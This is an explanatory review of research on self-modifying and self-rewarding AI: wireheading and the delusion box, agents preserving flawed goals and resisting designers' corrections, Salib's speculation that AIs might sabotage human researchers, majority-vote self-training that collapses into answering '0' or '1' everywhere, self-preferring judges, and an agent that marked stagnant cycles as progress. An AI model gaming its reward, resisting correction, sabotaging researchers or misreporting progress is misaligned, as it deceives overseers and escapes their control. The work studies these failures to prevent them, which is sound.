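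The ignorant agent's two values are equal because its formula omits who will choose the moves, which is the only thing the rewrite changes. Theorem 15 proves that the ignorant agent values any two plans equally if they differ only in a self-modification. It therefore has no motive to sabotage itself or to avoid doing so. It might submit the command while trying out strings of text, much as a Mars rover that doesn't know its computer is inside its own body might drive into a rock and break the computer.

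The realistic agent expects 0.6 from its present move and then 0.1 per step from a successor that no longer tries to win, which comes to 1.5. It therefore declines the rewrite even though it knows that its successor would be perfectly satisfied. Theorem 16 generalises this result. If the first policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic formula, then at every later time, along the course of events the agent actually follows,

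Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value under the original utility function. Whatever the agent has turned itself into by time t, its next action is as good, by its original goal, as the one the original version would have taken.

The proof goes one version at a time. Suppose the current version acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value. A successor without the flaw is available and has a higher expected value, so an optimal agent picks it instead. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent can still modify itself, for example to run faster, provided that the result pursues the original goal equally well.

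"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent will preserve the mistake and resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned about people's wishes, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because experiments usually lower utility in the short run. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent whose utility function is "the reward I receive" will not edit that function, but it may edit the chess program to report a win after every move.

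### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that could interfere with their own observations in this way. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world:

oₜ = d(oₜᵉ)

Here oₜᵉ is the observation the world sends, oₜ is the observation the agent receives, and d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d passes everything through unchanged. They then asked which of four idealised agents, each with a different utility function, would use the box.

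A reinforcement-learning agent, whose utility is the reward it observes, would set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It needs only to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. If P is that probability and r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will start using the box no later than when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 would therefore use the box once it was more than two-thirds sure of it.

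A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, and each step of delay halves the value, so it would use the box to produce those observations early. If real success takes 20 steps and faking the evidence takes 3, even a probability of about 1 in 130,000 that the box exists is enough to justify trying it. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly guessing its next observation, would use the box to replace its complicated observations of the world with a sequence it could always predict.

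The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which gets utility for ruling out possible explanations of its world. It can learn nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself, so it would not consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of the arguments are full proofs.

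These agents all make false progress by fooling their senses, but they do it in different ways. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, so it doesn't have to believe anything false. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to block out the real observations to achieve their objectives.

The reinforcement-learning agent also has a use for accurate information, which can help it protect its own code. Ring and Orseau considered a world that could alter the agent's code. In one special case, the only alternative to the current code was a simpleton that always received zero reward. Because the box guaranteed full reward for as long as the agent's code survived, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only goal was to preserve its code.

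### Utility functions that refer to the world

One reply is to give the agent a goal about the world rather than about its observations. Omohundro had made the same point about a chess robot. If the robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, a subprogram can raise its utility by increasing that number, which wouldn't work if its utility depended on the games it had actually won.

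Bill Hibbard developed this idea for agents that learn a model of their environment. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the delusion box with a 1954 experiment in which rats pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of their own brains. This is the origin of the term "wireheading". He notes that the comparison is exact only for reinforcement-learning agents, because the others have no reward signal to stimulate. His alternative is to calculate utility from the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. If B(s | a) is the agent's estimate of the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) the probability of then observing reward r, the two kinds of agent value an action as follows:

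Reinforcement learning: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

Model-based utility: V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The observed reward r does not appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. A chess agent of this kind would value a winning position on the board, and its model would predict that rigging a sensor doesn't produce one. But someone has to write u, which is manageable for chess, much harder for a goal such as making people happy, and harder still when the agent's model is a neural network whose internal representation of the world its designers can't read.

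Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to spare designers that work. Their agent treats each reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, much as a student might use marks to infer what a teacher values. They show that this alone leaves the agent valuing actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does, because it can rig its sensor and then take the high rewards as evidence that it has done well.

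They prevent this by restricting which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two ways to predict its reward. B(r | s) is its forecast of what the sensor will report, and C(r | s) is its forecast of what the true utility function would award, given its present beliefs about that function. An action is allowed only if the two agree for every reward and every state the action might lead to:

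B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Suppose the chess agent considers jamming its sensor at 1. It is certain that the sensor will then report 1, so B(1 | s) = 1. It still doubts that its designers value a jammed sensor, so C(1 | s) might be 0.5. Because these probabilities differ, the rule excludes the action, and nobody has to list forbidden tricks. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent's value for an action depends on the expected state of the world and not on the reward it will observe. The agent can still learn, which they compare to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your beliefs about whether there is any, but deciding to look or holding a photograph of milk in front of your eyes should not.

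The guarantee covers only a simplified case in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts them, and that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensor is working. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build forecasts that reliably agree in this way. The algebra tutor violates the assumption about rewards, because its marking was wrong from the start and nobody had tampered with it.

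### Proof and testing

Another approach is to restrict how an agent may change itself. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, the agent may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future utility. A sound proof rules out the ignorant agent's accidents because it must account for how the rewritten program will behave.

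A proof that an action will increase utility is only as good as the definition of utility it uses. Ring and Orseau remark that a Gödel machine would not stop their agent from using the delusion box. If utility is defined as observed reward, the box will increase the agent's utility, and a proof of this would be valid.

In practice, proofs are hard to find. The machine needs an exact description of its program, its environment and its utility function, plus a proof that covers everything the rewritten program might do. Computers can check such proofs for small programs with precise specifications. For a language model with billions of weights, nobody can define "gives helpful answers" in a form that a proof could use, let alone prove it from the weights. A strict rule would also reject many good changes just because the machine hadn't found a proof.

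Engineers therefore test changes rather than prove that they help. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses benchmark scores in place of proofs. Testing takes much less work than proof, and it also works on systems that nobody fully understands. But a test gives little information about cases it doesn't include. A rewrite that causes a serious fault on 1% of tasks will pass a test of 50 randomly chosen tasks about 60% of the time. A self-improving system may go through hundreds of rewrites, and if it keeps whatever scores best, it will tend to keep changes that exploit weaknesses in the test along with real improvements.

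### Would an AI be afraid of its successor?

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each change will do to it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, assumes the opposite in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a capable AI would have reason to avoid creating a more capable successor, because the successor would pose the same risks to it that advanced AI poses to people. The AI could not be sure that the successor would share its goals, and if their goals conflicted, the successor would probably win.

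Salib considers an AI that wants to make paper clips and builds a stronger AI to succeed it. If the first AI gives its successor a different task, such as collecting steel, the successor may take the first AI's hardware apart for the metal. If the first AI copies its own objective exactly, and that objective counts only the paper clips "I" make, the two become rivals. They could share an objective that counts every paper clip, but the successor might still learn a different goal from it. Suppose the first AI learned in training to value bending metal into paper clips. The successor might discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting instead. This is an improvement by the shared objective, but the successor no longer pursues what the first AI values. The first AI can't easily copy its real goal across either, because that goal is spread through billions of weights that it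 may understand no better than its designers do.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. It will pause if it recognises the danger before it can solve alignment. He thinks this order is likely because ordinary people can understand the danger, only a few experts can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". The AIs might even cooperate to slow down human researchers by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code.

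A rational agent would weigh the danger against the gain, so Salib's conclusion does not follow from the danger alone. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of achieving its goal as it is. An improved version would have a 90% chance if it kept the goal, and no chance if it didn't. If the AI thinks there is a 30% risk of losing the goal, upgrading gives it a 63% chance of achieving it, so it should upgrade. It should refuse only if the risk is above about 56%. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has less to lose, and might accept a very high risk.

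Some improvements, such as faster processors or a better calculator, also carry little risk to the agent's goals. Salib replies that building new hardware would make the AI easier to detect, and that a large enough increase in speed could change a mind's priorities. The second claim is plausible for a thousandfold increase but much less so for a modest one, and modest improvements can add up.

Even if the pause did happen, it might end at a bad time for people. An AI that learned to align its successors would be aligning them with its own goals. This might be easier for a system with a simple, harmful goal than for one with complicated humane values, so the harmful system might be the first to resume. Salib hopes people would use the pause to solve alignment before the AIs did.

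The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI gets to decide whether to build a successor. At Anthropic, people are already using models to build better models faster. This suggests that people will keep building successors whether or not a model has reason to object. It does not refute Salib's prediction, which was about AIs that could act on their own preferences and excluded tools with no awareness of their goals. Experiments are needed to find out what models do when someone lets them configure a successor.

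### From ideal agents to trained networks

Unlike the agents in these theorems, a trained neural network has no utility function that anyone can find by inspecting it, though it may have a learned goal. The realistic agent protects its goal by scoring possible futures with its present utility function, and a network that doesn't do this calculation lacks that protection. Omohundro expected powerful systems to work out their goals and write them down explicitly, but this is a prediction about future systems.

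Another difference is that a separate algorithm changes a network's weights during training, whereas in Everitt and colleagues' model self-modification is an action the agent chooses after considering the alternatives. The tutor that stopped giving x = 0 as an answer, for example, never considered and rejected its old goal. Everitt and colleagues say that Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent updates its estimates of how good each action is, does not count as self-modification in their framework. They define a policy as a map from an agent's whole history to an action, so an agent that responds differently after more experience can still be following the same policy. Theorem 16 therefore doesn't guarantee that ordinary learning will leave a goal intact.

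Self-training does resemble the hedonistic formula in one respect. When a tutor marks its own answers, each new version applies its own new standard, as the hedonistic agent does after a rewrite. Unlike that agent, the tutor does not plan to make its marking easier. But if an engineer compares candidate versions by the scores they give themselves, the most lenient marker has an advantage, so the process can still produce the easier standard that the hedonistic agent would have chosen deliberately.

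A network can still influence its updates indirectly, because the algorithm calculates them from the network's own attempts. The grid robot in Hubinger and colleagues' example protected its goal this way. A model that writes its own training data has more influence, and an agent that can edit its own prompts, memory or code is closer still to the agents in the theory, because it chooses part of what its next version will be. But it may not foresee what an edit will do. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agents know the consequences of every self-modification, and named this as the next assumption to relax, since a real agent would have to learn them.

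Researchers can test for such behaviour without assuming a utility function. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments for reinforcement-learning agents, including one that tests self-modification and another that tests reward gaming. Each environment has a performance function hidden from the agent, so researchers can compare the reward an agent collects with how well it does what they intended. Testing a model that edits its own instructions would require the same kind of hidden score, stored where the model can't change it.

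## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

In one common form of self-training, a language model answers each maths problem several times and earns a reward for each answer that matches its most frequent one. Researchers use the true answers only to measure the model's accuracy. Like the hidden score in the gridworlds, this measure shows when reward and real success diverge. In the best cases, reward and accuracy rise together for hundreds of updates, about as fast as if the model were training on the true answers. In several longer runs, the reward then jumped while accuracy collapsed.

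### From votes to rewards

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe a simple version of this majority-vote reward. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model answers a batch of problems, making many attempts at each one. In most of their experiments, a batch had 16 problems and the model made 32 attempts at each.
2. A program extracts the final answer from every attempt and treats the commonest answer to each problem as correct.
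3. Attempts that gave this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The updated model then supplies the votes for the next round.

The method depends on a generation-verification gap, which exists when a procedure for choosing among a model's attempts is right more often than a single attempt. Let y* be the correct answer to problem x, y a single attempt, and f the procedure that picks one of n attempts. The two accuracies, averaged over problems, are

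Generation: the probability that y = y*

Verification: the probability that f(x; y₁, …, yₙ) = y*

The gap between the accuracy of a majority vote and the average accuracy of a single attempt can be positive even when the vote is reliably wrong on some problems. Suppose a model gets three problems right on 60%, 55% and 35% of its attempts, and that on the third problem one wrong answer is more common than the right one. A single attempt is right 50% of the time on average. With enough attempts, the vote is right on the first two problems and wrong on the third, so its accuracy is 67%.

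Training narrows the gap in accuracy between the vote and a single attempt, and the gap disappears on a problem once all the attempts at it agree. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so the problem no longer contributes to the update.

### When the wrong answer wins the vote

Suppose that 45% of a model's attempts at a problem give the wrong answer A, 35% give the right answer B, and 20% give another wrong answer, C. If A wins the vote, the mean reward is 0.45. Each attempt's advantage, its reward minus that mean, is then:

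- A: 1 − 0.45 = +0.55
- B: 0 − 0.45 = −0.45
- C: 0 − 0.45 = −0.45

The update therefore makes the right answer less likely. If the reward were based on the true answer instead, the mean reward would be 0.35, and B would have an advantage of +0.65.

A toy model that stores one adjustable score per answer shows how quickly this can compound. Each score moves by share times advantage, as in the earlier mixture of policies, or about +0.25 for A and −0.16 for B. With a deliberately large step size, the shares change as follows:

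| Updates | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 1 | 54% | 28% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| 3 | 71% | 17% | 12% |

The mean reward equals A's share, so on this single problem it rises from 0.45 to 0.71 while real success halves. In practice, this false progress would be slower and less regular. With 32 attempts, A wins the first vote only about 70% of the time, and B wins most of the rest. If the right answer had started with the 45% share, the same arithmetic would have increased its share.

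### Why one answer to every problem earns full marks

A model can also earn the maximum reward without reading the problems. The proof is short. If m of the n attempts at a problem give the commonest answer, then

mean reward = m / n ≤ 1

The two sides are equal only when all n attempts agree. A model that answers "1" to everything always has m = n, so its mean reward is 1, the maximum. Its real success rate is the share of problems whose answer is 1. Any model that gives the same answer on all n attempts at each problem would get the same reward, including one that is always correct.

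The proof identifies the maximum but does not show that training will reach it. At first, a lone "1" among 32 attempts loses the vote and earns nothing. A default number could plausibly start winning on hard problems, where a model's answers are scattered and one with only four or five votes can win. It could then spread to other problems, since the same weights produce all the answers. The model also has more to gain on hard problems. If its most common answer has a 30% share, it earns 0.3 by trying honestly and 1 by always giving the same number, whereas on an easy problem it might already earn 0.9 by trying honestly.

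### The collapse

Shafayat's group tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights that had already received extra training in mathematics. They used three sets of training problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past papers of the American competition AIME, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set taken mostly from a competition-training website. They then measured the model's accuracy on competition problems it had not trained on.

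At its peak, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original, whichever dataset it had trained on. With MATH and AIME, it essentially matched the peak of a model trained on true answers. With DAPO, it improved at a similar rate to that model for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and reached about 75% of its final performance. The self-trained model's accuracy then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve.

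At the same point, the self-reward suddenly rose, so an engineer who saw only the reward would have thought that training was going better than ever. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, which measures how much the probabilities a model gives to each next piece of text have changed, also jumped, despite a small penalty for it in the training reward. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with 1 and a few incoherent scraps of text.

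Shafayat and colleagues also saw the collapse on MATH, after training for more than two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH, had mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

When the researchers trained the smaller model on only the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, its accuracy rose a little and then levelled off. They suspect the model soon settled on an answer to each problem, leaving the updates almost nothing to reinforce. A large training set keeps supplying new problems on which the model's answers still vary, so training pushes it harder towards a single answer that it can give to all of them.

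### Right working, wrong answer

As with the algebra tutor, the collapse could be a loss of skill or a change in the goal the model's answers serve. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which the skill survived. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems with a majority-vote reward, improved for a time and then collapsed after about 500 steps.

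At step 846, the model had to work out how to make a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. It multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and correctly got 68.4 grams, but then gave its final answer as 0. In another problem, it had to find the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. It derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both attempts earned the full reward because all the other attempts at those problems had also ended in 0.

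*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a different experiment. The model reduced a nested fraction to 109/33, added the numerator and denominator to get 142, and then gave the value as 0 in the next sentence.

This is what one would expect from a reward that depends only on the final answer. The vote doesn't penalise good working that the final answer ignores, so the working can survive after the answer has stopped depending on it. That is closer to a change in the model's learned goal than to forgetting. However, the evidence is only three hand-picked examples, and neither paper reports how often a collapsed model still works out the right result. The model that answered 1 to everything no longer produced any working.

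### Why wrong votes can still help

Self-trained models often improve by more than voting alone could explain, even though the arithmetic for answers A and B suggests that majority voting should do steady damage wherever the majority is wrong. If training only made a model commit to its existing majority answers, its accuracy could never exceed that of those answers. An earlier majority-vote method called TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above that limit.

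Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The toy model above stored a separate score for each answer to one problem, but a real model uses the same weights for every problem and updates them on a whole batch at once. In the paper's measurements, which used batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own votes, and the rest came from the other problems in the batch.

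In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The update still made a correct answer more likely on an estimated 82% of them. The wrong votes pushed the weights in many unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct votes pushed in a partly shared direction and added up.

The mathematics is that of a random walk. If B problems each push the weights by a similar amount in unrelated directions, the length of the total push grows as √B. If the pushes have a direction in common, it eventually grows as B. For a batch where a fraction ε of the majority answers are wrong, let R be the size of the sideways push from the errors, relative to the size of the update that true answers would have given. Then

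R² = ε · (sₑ² / s²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ]

Here sₑ is the typical size of one problem's error, and s is the typical size of its correct push. The term ρₑ measures how much the errors from different problems point the same way, and ρ measures this for the correct pushes.

A larger batch reduces the effect of unrelated errors but does almost nothing about errors that the problems share. Suppose that half the votes are wrong, that errors and correct pushes are equally large, and that ρ is 0.02, close to the measured value. If the errors are unrelated, R is 0.29 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.15 for a batch of 1,024. If the errors are as well aligned with each other as the correct pushes are, R is 0.54 for the smaller batch and 0.51 for the larger one.

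Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true rewards in two ways. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the average update still pointed in the same direction as with the true rewards. They then reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct attempts as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. The cosine between the updates from corrupted and true rewards, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from correct answers. When the majority vote set the rewards, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they examined.

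The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as taking a fresh sample of answers alone would have corrected. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

### What the short runs leave open

This analysis covers the beginning of training, before any collapse. The main run had 26 steps with two weight updates each, far fewer than the several hundred updates that preceded the decline on DAPO. But its batches were much larger than the DAPO run's 16 problems, so the model had seen a similar number of problems, about 6,700. In Wilson's models, the shared signal began to outweigh the noise at batch sizes of around 40 to 65 problems, so wrong votes may have had more influence in the DAPO run.

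Giving the same answer to every problem is also the clearest example of an error shared across problems. Once "0" starts to win votes across a batch, those votes should all push the weights in the same direction, and larger batches would not cancel them out. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since self-reward can work while a model's mistakes are varied but becomes dangerous as they become similar.

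Signs of trouble appeared even in the short run. The gap between the model's self-reward and its accuracy on the training problems widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while in a parallel run with true answers it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. The randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply after step 15. Across steps 3 to 11, the errors also added up slightly faster than a random walk would. Although the direction at each step was good, by step 20 the accuracy of the model's majority answers on 500 test problems had risen only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for the model trained on true answers.

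### Which models can learn this way

The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on maths, science and puzzles about graphs. When the reward came from majority voting, only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training kept improving. When they rewarded models for confidence in their own words, every model collapsed.

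When trained on a handful of maths problems with true answers, Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen but learned less that carried over to new problems, so a lack of variety, which the researchers first suspected, does not explain the difference. Whether a model's written reasoning supported its final answer predicted this learning better. Llama often reached correct answers through working that did not justify them, which suggests that it was memorising. A judge model assessed the reasoning and agreed fairly well with two other judge models, though the comparison used only a small sample.

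The researchers then tried to repair the weakness before self-training began. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 52 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mathematical text and about 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, but it failed when they used the same problems without the reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between model families because the underlying model was the same.

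The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B got worse under majority voting in this study but improved in the *Co-rewarding* experiments. There, majority-vote training on MATH raised its score on a standard maths test from 39.2% to 46.8%, almost equal to the 47.0% it reached with true answers. The two studies used different problems, and their difficulty may explain the disagreement. Some successes with Qwen may also be weak evidence for voting, since Wilson's group notes that Qwen models can benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

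### Stopping early and freezing the answers

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat's group held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and used their true answers to find the point where accuracy peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on all the other tests. This external check needs few true answers, but stopping early leaves the faulty reward in place and gives up whatever the model might have learned later.

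Another approach removes the loop. The researchers had the original model vote once on every problem and used the results as a fixed answer key. Training was much more stable than with fresh votes, and accuracy was comparable. Answering 1 to everything no longer earns much reward because most answers in the key are not 1. Many of them will be wrong, but training can still work surprisingly well. In Rahman's experiments, Qwen models kept most of their gains in maths and science even when 70% of the answer key consisted of their own most common mistakes.

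However, a fixed answer key can slow learning. At step 20 of their run, Wilson's group compared votes from the original model with votes from the current one. The original model's votes were right on 33% of problems and the current model's on 35%, but the original model's votes produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because smaller updates in roughly the right direction can still lead to a similar result if training continues long enough.

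Training on easier problems also helped. When Shafayat's group used only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data, and its final accuracy was comparable to that of training on the whole set with true answers. The group could pick these problems without an answer key by choosing the ones on which the original model agreed with itself most. The self-reward quickly reached about 0.9, so the model had little more to gain by gaming it. The group warns that a longer run could still collapse, and a system that always avoids hard problems may eventually stop learning anything new.

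### Cross-checking with rephrased questions

The *Co-rewarding* study tested a way to check a model's answers without knowing the correct ones. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reworded each problem. The model in training then answered both versions several times, and the majority answer to each version became the answer key for the other. An answer that depended on a problem's wording would lose its reward.

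Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the votes from a "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions. At each step, the teacher moved about 1% of the way towards the current model early in training and about 0.01% by the end. The table gives accuracy after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K |
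|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 71.2% | 26.2% |
| Ordinary majority vote | 78.6% | 73.4% | 64.1% |
| Rephrased questions | 78.4% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| Slow teacher | 80.6% | 77.8% | 91.9% |
| Both | 81.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |
| True answers | 86.6% | 83.6% | 85.1% |

Rephrasing alone barely helped on MATH500, a set of competition problems much harder than the school problems in GSM8K. It kept training stable on MATH, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. The collapse is not surprising, because a model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every rephrased question and passes the check.

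Rewarding the model for agreeing with a teacher worked better. A model that suddenly switches to answering 0 gets no reward while its teacher still gives other answers. But if the model could shift toward 0 slowly enough, the teacher would eventually answer 0 too. The published training curves cover only about 300 steps, too few to rule this out for a teacher that changes very slowly.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tried to make the reward depend on the working. After each step of reasoning, their method, CoVo, checks which candidate answer the model considers most likely. Correct attempts tend to favour their own final answer early and stay with it, so CoVo rewards that pattern and adds a bonus for exploring unusual steps. Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2% on a maths test after training with CoVo, compared with 51.8% after training with a standard method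 that used true answers. CoVo would catch a lone attempt that worked towards 68.4 and then answered 0. But if every attempt answered 0, the working would have no other candidate to favour, and the consistency part of the reward would be at its maximum.

### Adding a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a different self-reward to test how few true answers are enough to prevent a collapse. After Qwen3-4B-Base answered a school maths problem, the same model was asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with true answers.

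With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled with stock assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the same phrases worked on most of the judges. Accuracy also peaked and then fell with two of the frozen judges, both made by other developers. Unlike a stored list of answers, a frozen judge can still respond to persuasive wording.

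Rentschler and Roberts then gave the judge the true answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended run when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

The logarithm may partly explain why so few true answers were enough. The reward is the log of the probability the judge gives to "Yes", so a judge that is 90% sure gives about −0.1. A judge that has seen the true answer and puts the probability at 0.01% gives about −9.2. Being caught on one problem in a hundred therefore lowers the total reward by nearly as much as the other 99 problems combined. A majority-vote reward has no such penalty because its minimum is 0. If 10% of the problems used true answers and the rest used votes, a model that answered 1 to everything would still have a mean reward of at least 0.9.

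## Why do agents report progress that has not happened?

In the majority-vote experiments, researchers could measure a model's real performance by checking it against the right answers. Agents that run a website or a research project usually have no answer key. They make a change, decide whether it helped, and start the next cycle from there. If an agent accepts a harmful change, its later work builds on that change, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

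*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a July 2026 paper by Hyundoo Park and Byungho Choi, describes a consumer web service that ran an AI agent for about six weeks. The agent judged its cycles by whether they had produced a new analysis, and accepted all 57 that it evaluated. Over the same period, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but noticing it could also count as a new analysis. After an outside program began checking real results, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes. This is a single anonymous case with nothing to compare it to, so it doesn't establish what went wrong.

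### Do models prefer their own work?

The simplest explanation is self-preference, which occurs when a model acting as judge rates its own output more favourably than it deserves. This is hard to measure because a good model should often prefer its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round the problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden. For any one answer,

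bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its own author puts it third, the bias is two places.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge preferred its own answer would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above a rival's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked them best. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above a rival's only 18.8% of the time because they were weak, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

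Scores can also hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. This can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score but still ranks its own near the top. An engineer who looked only at the scores would have thought the model underrated its own answers.

Hiding the names evidently doesn't remove the bias, which fell by only 0.09 places when the researchers revealed them. Removing the marking criteria made almost no difference. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The study shows that each judge rates its own work differently than the others do, but not yet whose ratings are right, because the doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers.

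In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all differences in style. They gave ten models the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and had each model pick 20 for a story. The models then scored one another's selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance. But self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. They also found no significant self-preference in a second analysis that kept all ten judges.

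The researchers then labelled each selection, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when labelled as the judge's own. All ten judges showed this pattern. Naming the models had no such effect in the medical study, perhaps because a judge does not necessarily take a product name to refer to itself. An agent working in a loop is more like the judges that saw "your own selection", because its history shows that it made the change.

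Some apparent self-preference is just uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge had given a poor answer and then had to choose between it and a better one. They repeated the choice with another model's poor answer in place of the judge's own, and calculated

excess = P(judge picks its own poor answer) − P(judge picks another model's poor answer)

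On a set of competition maths problems, Llama 3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers about 33% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more than it picked other models', but this comparison used only 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty explained about 90% of the measured bias on average. The tests used older models, so this share may differ for current ones.

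The right remedy depends on the cause. Having a different model grade the work would remove self-preference, but it wouldn't help much if that model can't tell good work from bad either.

### One agent under three judges

Park and Choi tested whether a better judge would be enough. Their agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app, and its task was to get more people to sign up. The visitors were simulated. Each one's chance of signing up was

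P(sign-up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of four features: whether the page had a clear button inviting people to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps the process took and how long the text was. The simulator used the same random numbers for its visitors in every cycle of a run, so luck could not make a harmful change look helpful.

The sign-up counts were on a separate network that the agent could not reach. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that a trusted program could fetch a secret string from that network and that the agent could not. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

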